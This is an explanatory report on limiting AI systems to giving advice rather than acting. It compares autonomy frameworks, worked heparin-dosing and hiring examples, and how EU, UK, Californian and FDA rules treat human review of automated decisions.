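# Limiting AI systems to advice: why organisations do it, what the rules require, and how it compares with graduated autonomy

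## What an advisory-only cap is

An advisory-only cap deliberately limits an AI system to making recommendations. A person makes every decision and carries out every action, even where the software could do the task itself. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which ExxonMobil's engineers use in the company's oil and gas fields. It plans analyses, runs its own database queries and calls equipment-sizing software, but it may only advise.

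Advisory-only caps are common in medicine. According to *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), AI tools in healthcare tend to have a purely supportive role, and clinicians keep all decision-making authority. Depending on the workflow, clinicians see the AI's output from the start or only after forming a first view. The main alternative to a standing cap is graduated autonomy, in which an organisation expands a system's authority to act, task by task, as evidence accumulates, and withdraws it when things go wrong.

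An advisory-only cap lets an AI system fetch records and run calculations but forbids actions with consequences outside the software, such as changing a prescription or moving money. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a method for deciding what an AI agent may do in a given job, makes the same distinction. At its "recommend" level, a human both decides on and performs any consequential external action.

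### Capability and permission

A system's capability is what it is technically able to do, and its permitted autonomy is what an organisation or a rule allows it to do without a person. The same distinction applies to people at work. A junior engineer may be able to shut down a pump but still need a signature first. Zheng and colleagues base a two-step procedure on this comparison with human organisations. Reviewers first grade what the system can do, and the grade limits how much autonomy they may permit. They then ask whether the risk at a given level of autonomy is acceptable, considering how much damage an error could do, whether anyone could undo it and who would answer for it. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level, and if it is too high even at the lowest level, they send the system back for redesign.

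Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue more generally that autonomy is a design decision. Developers can keep the model, its tools and its environment fixed and still choose how much the user is involved, so a strong agent might consult its user before every step while a weak one runs unattended on a narrow job. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. In practice, agency depends heavily on tools, so an agent with only a calculator has very little agency even if it works without supervision.

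An organisation can impose a cap by instructing the system not to act or by withholding the tools and credentials it would need to act. Withholding them seems more reliable. Cuneo and colleagues advise engineers to enforce important prohibitions, where feasible, in ways that don't depend on how the agent interprets its instructions, because filters that inspect what an agent does are imperfect.

Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that low autonomy in high-stakes work is often intentional, because it forces review steps and keeps decision authority with people. The label "advisory" is therefore no guide to a system's quality, and an organisation may give up much more by capping an excellent system than by capping a mediocre one.

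### Four arrangements

There are four main arrangements between software that only informs and software that runs unattended. An invented case shows how they differ. A pump gives a hospital patient a continuous drip of heparin, a drug that slows clotting. Too much causes bleeding and too little lets a clot grow, so staff test the blood every few hours and adjust the rate. The latest test shows the blood clotting too slowly. The software calculates that the rate should fall from 18 to 15 units per kilogram of body weight per hour.

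Under *advice only*, the software displays the lower rate and its reasons, the doctor decides, and a nurse sets the pump. Failures usually happen when somebody follows a bad recommendation, so a person had the chance to prevent the harm. But if the software wrongly advises leaving the rate alone, nobody does anything, and there is no moment of action at which a person might pause. Cuneo and colleagues make the general point that recommendations can have consequential effects even when no one executes anything.

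Under *acting with approval*, the software writes the new order and sends it to the pump once the doctor approves it. The doctor may approve a wrong order, much as she might have followed wrong advice. This arrangement adds the risk that the pump receives something other than what she approved, perhaps because the software attached the order to another patient, or because someone corrected the patient's recorded weight in the meantime.

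In *supervised action that can be undone*, the software decides to lower the rate, does so, and notifies the nurse, who decides only whether to step in and restore the old rate. A failure now affects the patient directly, and how serious it is depends on how long it lasts. The patient may get the wrong rate for twenty minutes if the nurse notices quickly, or for six hours if nobody looks until the next blood test.

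Under *delegated action within limits*, the nurse no longer takes part in individual changes. The hospital's doctors and pharmacists set a target range for the blood test, a maximum rate and the conditions under which the software must stop and call someone. Within those limits, the software chooses and makes each change. Failures typically come from the limits, such as a range that suits most patients but not one who had surgery that morning. The same flaw will affect every similar patient. Zheng and colleagues describe this more generally as a shift from mistakes of execution to errors of design or specification.

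An advisory-only cap limits a system to the first arrangement. In the other three, the software carries out the actions itself, including the one in which a person approves every action.

### The published scales

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 review of the remote control of underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a ten-level scale of automation. At the lower levels, the computer offers options or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the human approves, and at level 6 it announces its choice in time for the human to stop it. From level 7 upward the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports to the human afterwards.

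Recent scales do not closely match this one or each other, largely because they measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, distinguishes scales that grade an agent's task performance from those that grade the agent's or the user's role.

Feng and colleagues grade the user's role. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval for something consequential, and an observer has an activity log and an emergency off-switch. The lowest role, the operator, does not distinguish between an assistant that only makes suggestions and one that carries them out once the user approves.

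Zheng and colleagues grade an agent's permission from A1 to A5. A1 is performing a bounded task when a person calls the agent, A2 is advice, A3 is action under supervision, A4 is pursuing a goal within fixed constraints, and A5 is authority to operate under a policy. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a clinical scale from A0 to A4: information, advice, execution after a human confirms, bounded delegated action, and adaptive autonomous management. Because A2 means advice on Zheng and colleagues' scale but execution with approval on the clinical one, describing a level in words is safer than using its code.

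| Arrangement | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Liu and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Levels 2–4 | Operator, in part | A2 | A0, A1 |
| Acting with approval | Level 5 | Operator, in part; approver, for consequential steps | A3, in part | A2 |
| Supervised action that can be undone | Level 6 comes closest | Collaborator, consultant | A3, in part | No level of its own; falls under A3 |
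| Delegated action within limits | Levels 7–10 | Approver, for routine steps; observer | A4, A5 | A3, A4 |

The two scales match only roughly, and they differ in substance on whether reversibility can replace approval. On the ExxonMobil scale it in effect can, because supervised action requires human approval, reversibility or some other way to limit the damage. On the clinical scale, software that acts without approval of the particular case has moved into delegated action, however easily someone could reverse the result. The more sensible view depends on whether anyone would notice an error in time to reverse it, which will vary a great deal between data pipelines and patient care.

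Liu and Liu also classify each pairing of a task with an action within a particular workflow, rather than the product as a whole. The heparin software, for example, might be allowed to book the next blood test itself but not to set the dose. Describing such a product as "advisory" or "autonomous" is therefore not very informative unless the description names the action.

### Two boundaries

Several writers draw a single line between advising and acting. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a governance guide for academic medical centres, places it between a system that suggests a course of action and one that executes the steps while a human "nominally supervises". *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* likewise treats the move from advisory support to delegated execution as critical. A single line leaves it unclear how to classify software that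 prepares everything and needs only a click from a person.

Liu and Liu define two boundaries. The first, the action-enablement boundary, separates advice from human-confirmed execution. A system crosses it when it starts to prepare actions in a form that a computer can execute, and each action then needs "explicit, informed, case-specific authorization" before release. The second, the delegation boundary, separates human-confirmed execution from delegated action. A system crosses it when it may execute an action without someone authorising that particular case at the time. For example, a system has crossed this boundary if it may change a patient's dose under a protocol that a committee approved in advance, without anyone authorising that specific change.

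A one-click "accept" button blurs the first boundary. Suppose the heparin software shows one beneath its recommendation. If the button only records the doctor's agreement, and a nurse then sets the pump by hand, the software has given advice. If the button files the order and reprograms the pump, the software had prepared an executable action before the doctor looked at the screen. The two screens can look identical, and a hospital could call both products advisory in good faith.

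The practical difference is the work that the click replaces. A doctor who writes the order herself enters the patient, the drug and the rate, and each entry is a chance to notice a problem, though also a chance to mistype. Feng and colleagues judge that an agent that needs only "a simple approval" to earn revenue poses similar risks to one that can earn it alone, which is a reason to take the difference seriously.

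The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) makes the related complaint that software has already ranked the options and set the default before anyone approves. This is true, but it is equally true of plain advice, so it is no reason to prefer having a person type the order over having them click to approve it.

Tying each approval to a specific action can solve part of the problem. In the fictional banking assistant that Cuneo and colleagues use as their example, the client approves an exact payee, amount, currency and date. The payment service checks that record before it pays, and a changed payee requires a new approval. This guards against the software executing something the client never saw, but the client can still approve a payment without reading the details.

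Review is nominal when the person signing off does not examine the advice or cannot change the result. Lawmakers have begun to write tests to rule this out. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that a draft Utah bill requires a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific individual.

### Reversibility

An action is reversible if someone can undo it without unacceptable expense, effort or harm. Safin and Balta insist that this depends on the action, not on who authorises it. A caseworker can amend a pending note before submission, but an agency needs a formal cancellation or an appeal to take back a completed filing, whether a person or a program submitted it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) likewise scores a system's authority to act and the reversibility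 of its actions separately, each from 1 to 3. A single 3 puts the system in the highest risk tier.

The heparin case shows why a yes-or-no answer is not enough. The nurse can restore the old pump setting in seconds, but the drug already in the patient's blood stays there until the body clears it or a doctor gives an antidote. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a companion article on AI that controls physical equipment, breaks the broader idea of recoverability into parts. Staff must be able to detect the failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and its consequences must be limited. With heparin, anyone can interrupt the failure by stopping the pump, and an antidote can compensate for it, but detecting it is harder if the next blood test is hours away.

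An advisory-only cap can leave the decision to take an irreversible step with a person. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* places the value of human oversight there, before irreversible or high-consequence actions, rather than in "a nominal final review". The cap does not make the action itself any more reversible, since the drug is in the patient's blood once the nurse has followed the software's advice.

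### What a person adds, and what a person takes away

That benefit depends on what the person does with the advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. For example, the software recommends 15 units when the right figure is 12, and the doctor orders 15. Wrongful override is the opposite error, in which a person rejects correct advice and makes a mistake that the system acting alone would not have made. For example, the doctor distrusts the software, leaves the rate at 18, and the patient bleeds. Feng and colleagues, who defend user involvement, acknowledge that when information is too complex for users to follow, involving them may introduce mistakes the agent would have avoided.

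Supporters of graduated autonomy start from this possibility. They treat advice-only operation as a stage that a system may leave, whereas a standing cap keeps it there however well it performs. Under Zheng and colleagues' scheme, an organisation can begin with advice, build up its means of reversing errors, let the system act under supervision, and return to advice if conditions change, without changing its rating of what the software can do. The American Medical Association similarly holds that AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence, Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA*, an article for *Becker's Hospital Review*. Liu and Liu, however, regard greater autonomy as optional and accept that advice, or execution after human confirmation, may remain the right level for some actions.

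Both sides cite safety records, but Cuneo and colleagues warn that an absence of incidents is meaningful only if the organisation's monitoring could have detected failures. This applies to a capped system as much as to one that acts alone. If doctors accept nearly everything the heparin software recommends, a year without complaints might mean that the advice was good or that nobody was checking it.

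The choice of comparison matters as much as the quality of the record. If a doctor does better with the software than without it, that supports using the software as an adviser but doesn't justify limiting it to advice. The same doctor might still do worse than the software working alone within tight limits, or than software that acts while a nurse watches and can reverse what it does. Evidence for a cap therefore has to show whether keeping the decision with a person reduces harm, and compared with which alternative.

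## Rules on automated decisions about people

An organisation may limit an AI system to advice for legal reasons, even without evidence about harm. A law can require a person to make the decision, impose lighter duties when a person makes it, or set a test for whether the person really made it. The EU's AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's amended version of the GDPR and California's privacy regulations combine these approaches in different ways.

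All four laws concern who makes a decision, and very little in them depends on who carries it out. Once a recruiter has properly considered an application, her employer's legal position is much the same whether she sends the rejection herself or approves it for the software to send. An advisory-only cap, which also requires a person to carry out the decision, goes further than any of these laws requires.

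### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems. A large group of these are intended for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in eight areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, and some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 deals with human oversight. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context. The provider can build the measures in or specify measures for the deployer to take. Paragraph 4 then lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do:

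- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

Article 14 requires a good deal less than limiting a system to advice. It refers to reversing what a system has done and to a stop button, which implies that the system can act. A high-risk system that acts by itself while somebody watches could satisfy the article, and because the required oversight varies with the "level of autonomy", the legislators evidently expected some high-risk systems to have more autonomy than others. The provider also only has to *enable* oversight, so a provider that supplies clear displays, sound instructions and a working override has met its duty under this article even if nobody ever uses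 the override.

The item on automation bias applies "in particular" to systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, so the drafters saw advice itself as a source of risk.

Paragraph 5 comes closest to requiring a human decision. It covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The paragraph then allows software to carry out the resulting action. The confirmation requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

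### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) looks more promising for a provider that hopes to benefit from limiting its system to advice. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. A system can never qualify if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as performance at work, reliability or health.

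According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool that only recommends can still materially influence a decision that somebody else takes. Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change, so a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The person's role matters only as evidence that the software's task is procedural, preparatory or a refinement of finished work.

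In the Commission's examples, software can lose the exemption by doing much less than advising on a decision. A program may look up the legal provisions and internal guidance relevant to a benefits decision, because it does not analyse the claim itself. If it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, it plays "a decisive role" and is no longer preparatory. Software for visa files may scan documents, sort them into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it loses the exemption if it labels documents as more or less useful or suggests next steps. Software that checks a finished human decision may flag errors and contradictions, but it loses the exemption if it proposes a substantially different answer.

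If a provider divides a product into modules that look harmless individually, the European Commission would still assess them as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence individual decisions. It would treat AI agents that work together the same way. The Commission adds that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples or sales material promote those uses.

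The exemption therefore covers systems that do less than advise. Limiting software to recommending outcomes for individual people does not qualify it. Providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify, but those that claim the exemption must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the registration requirement but simplified it.

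The same regulation, dated 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The new dates are from the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026.

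The guidelines are also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the European Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's view of recommendations strongly indicates how regulators will apply the Act at first, but a provider could still challenge that view in court.

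### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR comes much closer to requiring a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person objects. The article allows such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

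Article 22 also gives organisations a strong incentive to put a person in charge of decisions, because it applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that organisations could not avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision, and had to consider all the relevant data.

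Case C-634/21, which the Court of Justice decided on 7 December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-information agency. SCHUFA uses personal data to calculate the probability that somebody will repay a debt, and supplies this score to banks and other businesses. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only informed its customers and that they took the decisions, an argument that any supplier of advisory-only software could make.

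The Court rejected it in three steps. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness. The calculation was plainly automated, and it was profiling. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant. The Court concluded that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

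This came from a worry about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require the agency to give the applicant an explanation. The bank might have to give her one, but it would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on the score for the judgment to apply, and "almost all cases" was a finding about one lending market. A lender that treats the score as one factor among several, and often lends to people with poor scores, would probably fall outside the judgment. The Court also did not ban credit scoring, and left the German court to examine whether national law supplied a valid exception.

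In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a bill separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left the article unchanged. The new wording would state when solely automated decisions are allowed and make clear that the contract exception can apply even if a person could have taken the decision. This would weaken the requirement for a human decision without removing the protections that apply to automated decisions.

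### The UK's move from prohibition to safeguards

The UK has gone further in allowing automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Most organisations may now take significant decisions solely by automated means if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

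Two restrictions on automated decision-making (ADM) remain, according to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. An organisation that uses especially sensitive data, such as health data, needs either the person's explicit consent or both a contractual or legal ground and a substantial public interest. Organisations also cannot base automated decisions on "recognised legitimate interest", a list of pre-approved purposes for using personal data.

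The law thus still requires a human decision mainly where sensitive data is involved. Elsewhere, companies have less incentive than before to keep a person involved, although real human involvement still takes a decision outside the new articles. A company that removed the person from an ordinary credit decision used to need one of three exceptions, but now it has to meet a set of duties instead. A company considering graduated autonomy can budget for meeting them.

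The statute now sets the test for whether the human decision is real. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to the ICO, for involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, consider the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to alter the result. The reviewer should also be trained well enough to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks.

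A reviewer must check every decision about a person, because any decision missed by occasional spot checks has no meaningful human involvement. The review must happen before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement. The ICO also tells organisations to consider how heavily the decision relies on profiling, since reviewers may find a complex profile difficult to explain or challenge.

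In one of its examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. This counts as meaningful involvement, so a simple process may be enough. The manager can check the software's count against the clock records. A score that combines hundreds of features is much harder to check, and the same manager with the same authority might have little to add.

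This guidance is a consultation draft dated 31 March 2026. The ICO's introduction to the full set of chapters, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

The ICO names online recruitment without meaningful human involvement as a practice with significant effects. In audits published in November 2024, it found that some recruitment products let employers filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that some inferred candidates' gender or ethnicity from details such as their names. Even a careful recruiter cannot correct for excluded candidates if they see only the filtered list.

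### California's three-part test

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on that technology. Significant decisions include those about jobs, pay, lending, housing, education and healthcare.

The regulations define the technology as anything that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Software substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these conditions is not met, the business must assess the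 risks, notify people before using the technology on them, and explain on request how it was used. It must also let them opt out, subject to exceptions.

An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer used as a primary factor. The agency dropped that wording in 2025. This brought California close to the position that SCHUFA had argued unsuccessfully before the EU Court of Justice, that a score is only advice as long as a competent person considers it and decides.

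### One hiring decision under four laws

Suppose a company with offices in Berlin, Manchester and Los Angeles advertises a job in each city and receives 400 applications for each. Software the company bought reads each CV, scores the applicant from 0 to 100 and recommends 20 people for interview. A recruiter in each office makes the decision. One applicant scores 41, and the software recommends rejecting her.

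In the first version, the recruiter opens all 400 applications, including those with low scores. She has learned what the score measures and where it tends to go wrong. She spends about three minutes on each application, or 20 hours in total, and moves several people up or down. She reads the application that scored 41, agrees that the applicant has too little experience, and rejects it.

In Berlin, GDPR Article 22 does not apply because the recruiter's review means the decision is not solely automated. The score would not count as a decision under the SCHUFA judgment either, because the recruiter does not draw strongly enough on it. In Manchester, the review is meaningful, so Articles 22A to 22D do not apply, though the ICO would expect a record of what the recruiter did. In Los Angeles, the recruiter meets all three parts of the test, so the duties on automated decision-making technology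 do not apply.

Under the AI Act, by contrast, the software in Berlin will be high-risk from December 2027, regardless of the 20 hours of reading. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, and the Commission's draft guidelines discuss a nearly identical case. Recruiters in that case may review, override or supplement the software's rankings, but the tool is still high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to their decisions. Evaluating applicants' suitability in this way is also profiling, which rules out the exemption.

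In the second version, the recruiter sees a list of 380 names under the heading "not recommended" and clicks "confirm all". She could open any file but opens none. The software has still only given advice, and a person has formally made every decision.

In Berlin, the company has made 380 solely automated decisions and needs an exception. Consent is doubtful when an applicant who refuses it might miss out on a job. The company could argue that automation was necessary for a contract, and the 2018 guidelines accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need automated sifting to produce a shortlist. The argument is weak for 400 applications, which one person could read in half a week. The supplier may also have a problem under the SCHUFA judgment if it decides for itself how and why it scores people. If it only processes data on the employer's instructions, responsibility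 is more likely to stay with the employer.

The Manchester office can lawfully carry on if it uses no sensitive data and has another valid legal basis. It must provide the safeguards, so the applicant who scored 41 can ask for a person to look at her case and contest the rejection. The Los Angeles office fails the second part of California's test because nobody analysed the output. It must give applicants a notice, and an explanation if they ask for one. It does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer, or if it uses the software only to assess their ability to do the job and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

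The AI Act classification is unchanged. The company will have its own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. One click for 380 people would be poor evidence that it had done so.

### When the advice settles the outcome

A third version is probably more common than either of these. The recruiter carefully reads the 50 applications with the highest scores and never opens the other 350. Under the ICO's draft test, each rejection needs its own review, so she made only 50 of the decisions and the software made the other 350, even though she would look conscientious to anyone watching. The same recruiter's review can therefore be real for some applicants and nominal for others.

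Limiting a system to advice can exempt it from legal duties even when its advice still settles the outcome. Where human decisions carry fewer duties, an organisation has a reason to keep a person in the process, and the least expensive reviewer is one who approves everything. Applicants may lose protection as a result. A job applicant in Manchester who is rejected by software alone can demand human intervention, but one rejected by a recruiter after a real review that the software heavily influenced has no such right under Articles 22A to 22D. The general rules on fair use of personal data still apply. In US medical regulation, the Food and Drug Administration's exemption for some decision-support software creates a similar incentive.

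The ICO and the California agency examine whether the human reviewer understood the output, looked at the case and could have changed the result. The EU's institutions put more weight on how much the advice influences the decision. The SCHUFA judgment depended on how closely banks' decisions followed the score, and the Commission's draft guidelines would make a hiring tool high-risk if it "appreciably influences" the decision, regardless of who signs it off.

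Each approach has a weakness. An organisation can document a process that involved little thought, and a regulator who sees only the log will find it hard to tell whether someone spent three minutes reading the file or just had it open. Influence is easier to measure, since anyone with the records can count how often decisions match the advice. But, as with the heparin software, near-total agreement can mean either good advice or no checking. A strict rule on influence would also give careful and careless employers the same duties, which would remove one reason to be careful.

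For high-stakes uses such as hiring, the EU's approach seems sounder because the protections do not depend on what the recruiter was thinking. It also gives companies less legal reason to limit software to advice. If the software carries the same high-risk duties whether it advises or acts, a company has to justify the limit by its effect on errors. The process tests cover the reviewer's training, authority and attention, but not the share of the software's errors that she notices and corrects. Experiments on automation bias suggest that even a trained and attentive reviewer can miss many of them.

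## Rules for medical software, drug manufacture and banking

Regulators draw the line between advice and action differently across industries. In American medicine, that line can determine whether a product needs official review before sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but since 2016 federal law has not counted some software that advises health professionals as a device.

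### The FDA's exemption for advice

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's briefing from January 2026, lists the four criteria for the exemption, which Congress created in the 21st Century Cures Act. Software must meet all of them:

- Its developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from other monitoring equipment.
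- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a healthcare professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

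The exemption gives developers a reason to build software that advises rather than acts. Software that reprograms a drug pump does more than support a professional's decision, so it is a device, and its developer will usually need evidence that satisfies the FDA. If the software only displays the same calculation and the reasons for it, the developer may be able to sell it without approaching the FDA.

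Limiting a product to advice is not enough to qualify for the FDA exemption, however. Software that reads X-rays is a device even if a radiologist makes every decision, and so is software whose reasoning the doctor cannot check. The criteria also concern what the developer intends, so a product does not obviously lose the exemption because doctors at one hospital accept everything it recommends. The UK and Californian tests of human involvement, by contrast, depend on what the reviewer does.

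### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the exemption. The old guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new guidance, the FDA intends not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) points out that the FDA gives examples of when only one option is clinically appropriate but doesn't define the term.

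Cooley describes software that gives a single recommendation as potentially exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, take the change to mean only that the FDA has chosen not to regulate such software, which still fails the criterion on recommendations. The result for developers is the same for now, but the FDA can reverse that choice much more easily than Congress can repeal an exemption.

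The FDA takes the same approach to some risk scores. It would tolerate software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a common blood test. It would regulate the software if the prediction covered the next 24 hours, or if it relied on genetic data with no established relevance. The FDA would also tolerate software that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a report with a specific diagnosis, for a professional to revise and finalise. If the software analysed the image itself, it would be a device.

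Lawyers disagree about how far the rules on urgent decisions have changed. Arnold & Porter conclude that the FDA no longer automatically excludes software for time-critical decisions under the criterion on recommendations. Gonzalez and Newberger note that such software still fails both that criterion and the one on independent review in the guidance's examples. Cooley also lists recommendations that need a response within about 24 hours as device functions. All three agree that a prediction about the next 24 hours needs FDA review, so the change probably matters little in the clearest cases.

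The heparin software from the earlier example would probably remain a device even if it only displayed a new rate, because a doctor has to act on that advice within hours and has little time to check the calculation. The exemption is better suited to slower decisions, such as whether to start a patient on a drug to prevent heart disease.

The FDA made these changes without inviting public comment. Arnold & Porter suggest that opponents might challenge the guidance in court on that ground.

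### The objection that advice escapes testing

Bad advice and bad automatic actions can both cause harm, but only products that act automatically must pass the FDA's review. Although Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, they worry that risk scores and suggested diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

The guidance partly addresses this. According to Cooley, software counts as a device if it lacks verification and validation or does not draw on well-understood and accepted sources. But the developer is the first to judge whether its own product counts as a device, and the FDA may never see the evidence.

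The exemption therefore relies heavily on the doctor to catch errors. Showing her the software's reasons helps if they contain a visible mistake, such as an outdated blood pressure reading. It helps much less if the software systematically underestimates the risk for patients like hers, because she sees one patient at a time and each estimate looks plausible. A premarket trial can find such errors by comparing hundreds of predictions with what happened.

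The FDA does take the doctor's limits into account: it considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when judging whether a professional can really review the advice. Arnold & Porter say the discussion of automation bias was removed from the guidance, but Cooley found it under the criterion on independent review, as did Gonzalez and Newberger. Cooley complains that the FDA's only cited support is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That is a weak citation for a rule about doctors, but the concern may still be valid.

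### The eye-screening system that decides alone

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image or the result. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

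The developer, IDx, had to show that the system worked in the kind of clinic that would use it. In a trial published in 2018, Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff without experience of eye photography operated the camera after about four hours of training. The company locked the software before the trial began. Specialists at an independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers compared the system's results with those grades.

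The trial's minimum targets, set in advance, were 85% for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the system detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears). Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system detected 173 of them, or 87%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or 90%.

The FDA accepted a system that missed 25 of 198 cases. Each missed patient might have gone home with advice to return in a year. But people with diabetes often skip their yearly visit to a specialist, so many patients would otherwise have had no eye examination at all. The FDA authorised the system only for adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with a particular camera.

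The FDA's decision left open who would pay for a wrong result, which American courts decide under state law. IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepted liability for its system's diagnostic errors and took out malpractice insurance. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted the position that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. A clinic that ignored a referral would still be responsible for that mistake.

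With advisory software, more of the risk falls on the doctor, who may face a malpractice claim for following bad advice. By limiting its software to advice, a developer can save the cost of a clinical trial and leave much of the liability with its customers. These commercial reasons for the limit apply whether or not it protects patients.

American law does not exempt medical advice in general. The FDA regulates advice most lightly when it is based on information that a doctor can read for herself. An advisory version of IDx-DR would still analyse medical images, so it would need FDA review too.

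### Insurance software that may approve but not refuse

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent health professional must decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

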